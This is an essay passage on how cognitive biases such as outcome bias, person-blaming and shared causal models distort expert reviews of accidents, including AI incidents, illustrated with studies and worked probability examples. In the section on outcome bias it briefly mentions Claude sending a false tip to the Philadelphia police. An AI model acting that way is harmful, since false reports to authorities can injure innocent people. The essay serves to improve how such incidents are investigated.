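| Group | Little or no harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25% | 27% | 34% |
| Healthcare staff | 13% | 13% | 25% |
| Safety experts | 15% | 12% | 24% |

Lea and colleagues found that experts held staff less responsible than the public did and were less likely to choose punishment. They conclude that expertise reduces outcome bias without removing it, but their figures don't establish a reduction. The share of experts who chose punishment was 10 percentage points higher when the outcome was death than when there was little harm, about the same increase as in the public. With only 41 experts, that increase amounts to four people, so the study cannot show whether experts are more or less sensitive to the outcome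 than the public.

Outcome bias can lead a reviewer to under-react to one failure and over-react to another, even if both have the same cause. A reviewer with this bias would judge Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police much more harshly if the spam filter had missed it. Lea and colleagues argue that laws requiring investigations only of more harmful incidents give outcome bias official approval, although a hospital with few investigators has good reasons to look into deaths first.

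### Professionals who blame the person

Experience can also strengthen a mistaken habit. MacLean and Dror (2023), in *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators*, measured how much more readily people attribute an accident to a person than to the situation. In the combined results of several experiments, professional investigators showed this tendency more strongly than students. The professionals were also wrongly confident that they were objective.

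An investigator's files record whom earlier investigators blamed, which may differ from what caused the accidents. She therefore can't rely on them to show that people cause most of the accidents she sees. If the control-room reviewer read 100 files on harmful shifts with the tool, about 87 would seem to confirm that operators are the problem, and she would be more confident in her wrong graph than a student who had never seen a file.

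MacLean (2010) surveyed professional investigators and found that they typically knew the people, jobs and equipment involved in the incidents they investigated, and regarded this knowledge as largely helpful. It can help an investigator understand how a machine works, but knowing that an operator has a reputation for carelessness may encourage the investigator to stop looking after finding a careless act.

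In *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a survey of 108 Swedish investigators, those in healthcare, transport, nuclear power and rescue services differed in how far they saw the "human factor" as the dominant cause of accidents. This may be because the industries have different kinds of accidents. But if an AI system failed in a similar way in a hospital and on a railway, the two investigations might start from different assumptions.

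### Whether reviewers agree with one another

A conclusion may be unsafe to rely on even if trained reviewers consistently reach it. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anesthesiologists used a standard procedure to review 48 reports. They agreed more often than expected by chance on whether the care was appropriate, whether there was human error and whether better monitoring would have prevented the mishap. Their type of practice, years of experience and previous experience of reviewing mishaps did not seem to affect agreement.

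This is encouraging, but it shows only that reviewers agreed more than they would by chance (p < 0.0001). With so many reviewers and reports, even modest agreement could produce a p-value that small. Reviewers can also agree because they share a bias. If they all know that a patient died, they may all judge the care harshly, and the experiment with altered outcomes suggests that many would judge the same care less harshly if the patient had recovered.

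There is little direct evidence on how consistently trained investigators classify the causes of accidents, as opposed to the quality of care. When the two researchers classified AI incidents involving children, their agreement on the type of failure fell below the usual standard, but they were working from public reports and using categories their own team had designed.

Investigators may also agree because they follow similar instructions. The eight accident investigation manuals in the study mentioned earlier all treated accidents as a sequence of events with several contributing factors. *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (Cedergren and Petersen, 2011) compared national accident investigation boards and drew attention to the rules investigators use to decide when to stop looking for causes. These rules are partly arbitrary. They depend on often unstated assumptions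 about how accidents happen, which investigators take from their own understanding and their methods.

In the Tempe crash, an investigator who stopped at the last human error would have named the driver. One who continued until she reached a management decision would have named the removal of the second employee. If either investigator sat on a board whose members all used her stopping rule, she would find that her colleagues agreed with her.

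### Hiding information from reviewers

Reviewers could avoid outcome bias by judging what people did before learning how it turned out. If the anesthesiologists had not known whether an injury was permanent, its permanence could not have changed their ratings. Blinding them in this way might not have led them to recommend better remedies, however, and Lea and colleagues list blinding among the safeguards that researchers still need to test in investigations.

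Other information about a case can also mislead experts. In *Paediatric femur fractures*, clinicians from five specialties judged whether children's broken thigh bones pointed to abuse. Contextual information influenced judgments in every specialty, and more experienced clinicians were no less affected. The researchers recommend a procedure that controls what information clinicians receive.

Even relevant information can distort a conclusion if two people use it at different stages, because it may be counted twice. Suppose a manager and an investigator start with even odds that an operator was inattentive. The shift log triples those odds and the operator's record of earlier warnings doubles them, so the two should arrive at 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. If the investigator lets the warnings influence her reading of the log and the manager then counts them again, they will arrive at 12 to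 1, or 92%. The manager could prevent this by withholding the warnings until the investigator has reported on the log.

Hiding information can make an investigation harder. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* notes that investigators often need context to decide how someone died, for instance whether a gunshot wound was a suicide. The outcome of an AI incident can likewise help an investigator find its cause, because knowing which data leaked may show which filter failed. She could judge a decision before learning its outcome and then use the outcome to look for the cause, but this takes more time and may require a second person to prepare the file.

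A more serious problem is that whoever decides what is irrelevant relies on a causal model. A manager who thinks attention depends only on the operator might remove the tool's settings from the control-room files as a distraction but keep the operator's disciplinary record. The reviewer could not then discover that inattention rises when the tool is on. Hiding the outcome would not correct the reviewer's causal model either.

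Many experts would also resist measures to prevent bias. *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* surveyed over 400 forensic scientists from 21 countries. Most agreed that bias was a problem in their field, but few believed that it affected them personally. Many opposed procedures that other sciences commonly use to prevent bias, and thought willpower was enough.

In *Investigating Workplace Investigators*, MacLean and Schael tested an easier safeguard that withholds no information from investigators. They gave professional investigators and students biasing background information, then a witness statement that mixed possible facts with opinions. Some participants separated the facts from the opinions before judging the statement and the likely causes of the event, and others did so afterwards. Those who separated them first misclassified fewer opinions. This would help a reviewer notice that "the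 operator was careless" is an opinion, but she could still fit a wrong causal graph to the remaining facts.

### Experience without correction

Experts usually improve when they find out whether they were right. *Model of safety inspection* (Woodcock, 2014) reports that amusement ride inspectors, and inspectors surveyed in two other fields, typically received no feedback on their performance. Inspectors look for hazards before an accident, but people who investigate accidents probably also get little feedback, because serious accidents are rare.

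Suppose the control-room reviewer blames an operator, and the company replaces him with someone who is inattentive just as often when the tool is on. There is still a 40% chance that the next 100 shifts with the tool will pass without harm, and the reviewer could easily take that outcome as proof that her remedy worked. If the company withdrew the tool instead, the chance of 100 harmless shifts would be 68%, so she could learn little about which remedy was better from the results of one recommendation.

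Experts do not always reconsider their beliefs when an accident contradicts them. Reiman and Rollenhagen argue that major accidents have proved models of safety wrong, but only until someone explained the accidents in hindsight as fitting an existing model.

Using several reviewers helps if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each have a 70% chance of finding the right cause and their errors are independent, a majority will be right 78% of the time. If they all learned the same wrong model, the majority will be right no more often than one of them alone. A company could benefit more from adding a reviewer with a different background, such as someone who studies how people supervise machines, than from adding another engineer from the same team.

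Many investigations don't have several reviewers. Lea and colleagues say that one person often investigates a less serious incident, and that one person may do most of the analysis even when a team signs the report. *Closing investigations*, a study of patient safety investigations, describes a small number of investigators with heavy workloads, whose individual competence and approach mattered a great deal.

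The best reason to hope that expert reviewers do better is that they can get evidence lay people never see. The NTSB could check the driver's account in Tempe against the tablet's data, and Anthropic could rerun its own models. But access to evidence only helps if reviewers use it. The doctors could see every patient's outcome and still believed the labels. The Swedish investigators, who reported that they had too few staff, also made too little use of data from risk analyses and audits. Reviewers could use such records to learn how a system performs when nothing has gone wrong.

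Reviewers also face limits that have little to do with their causal beliefs. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators and found that many different things kept them from fixing the causes they had found. Most of these were more like the working conditions that investigators look for in accidents than like bias. An AI company that wants better reviews may therefore need to give its reviewers enough time, access to ordinary records and the freedom to recommend expensive changes, as well as training in how to draw better causal graphs.
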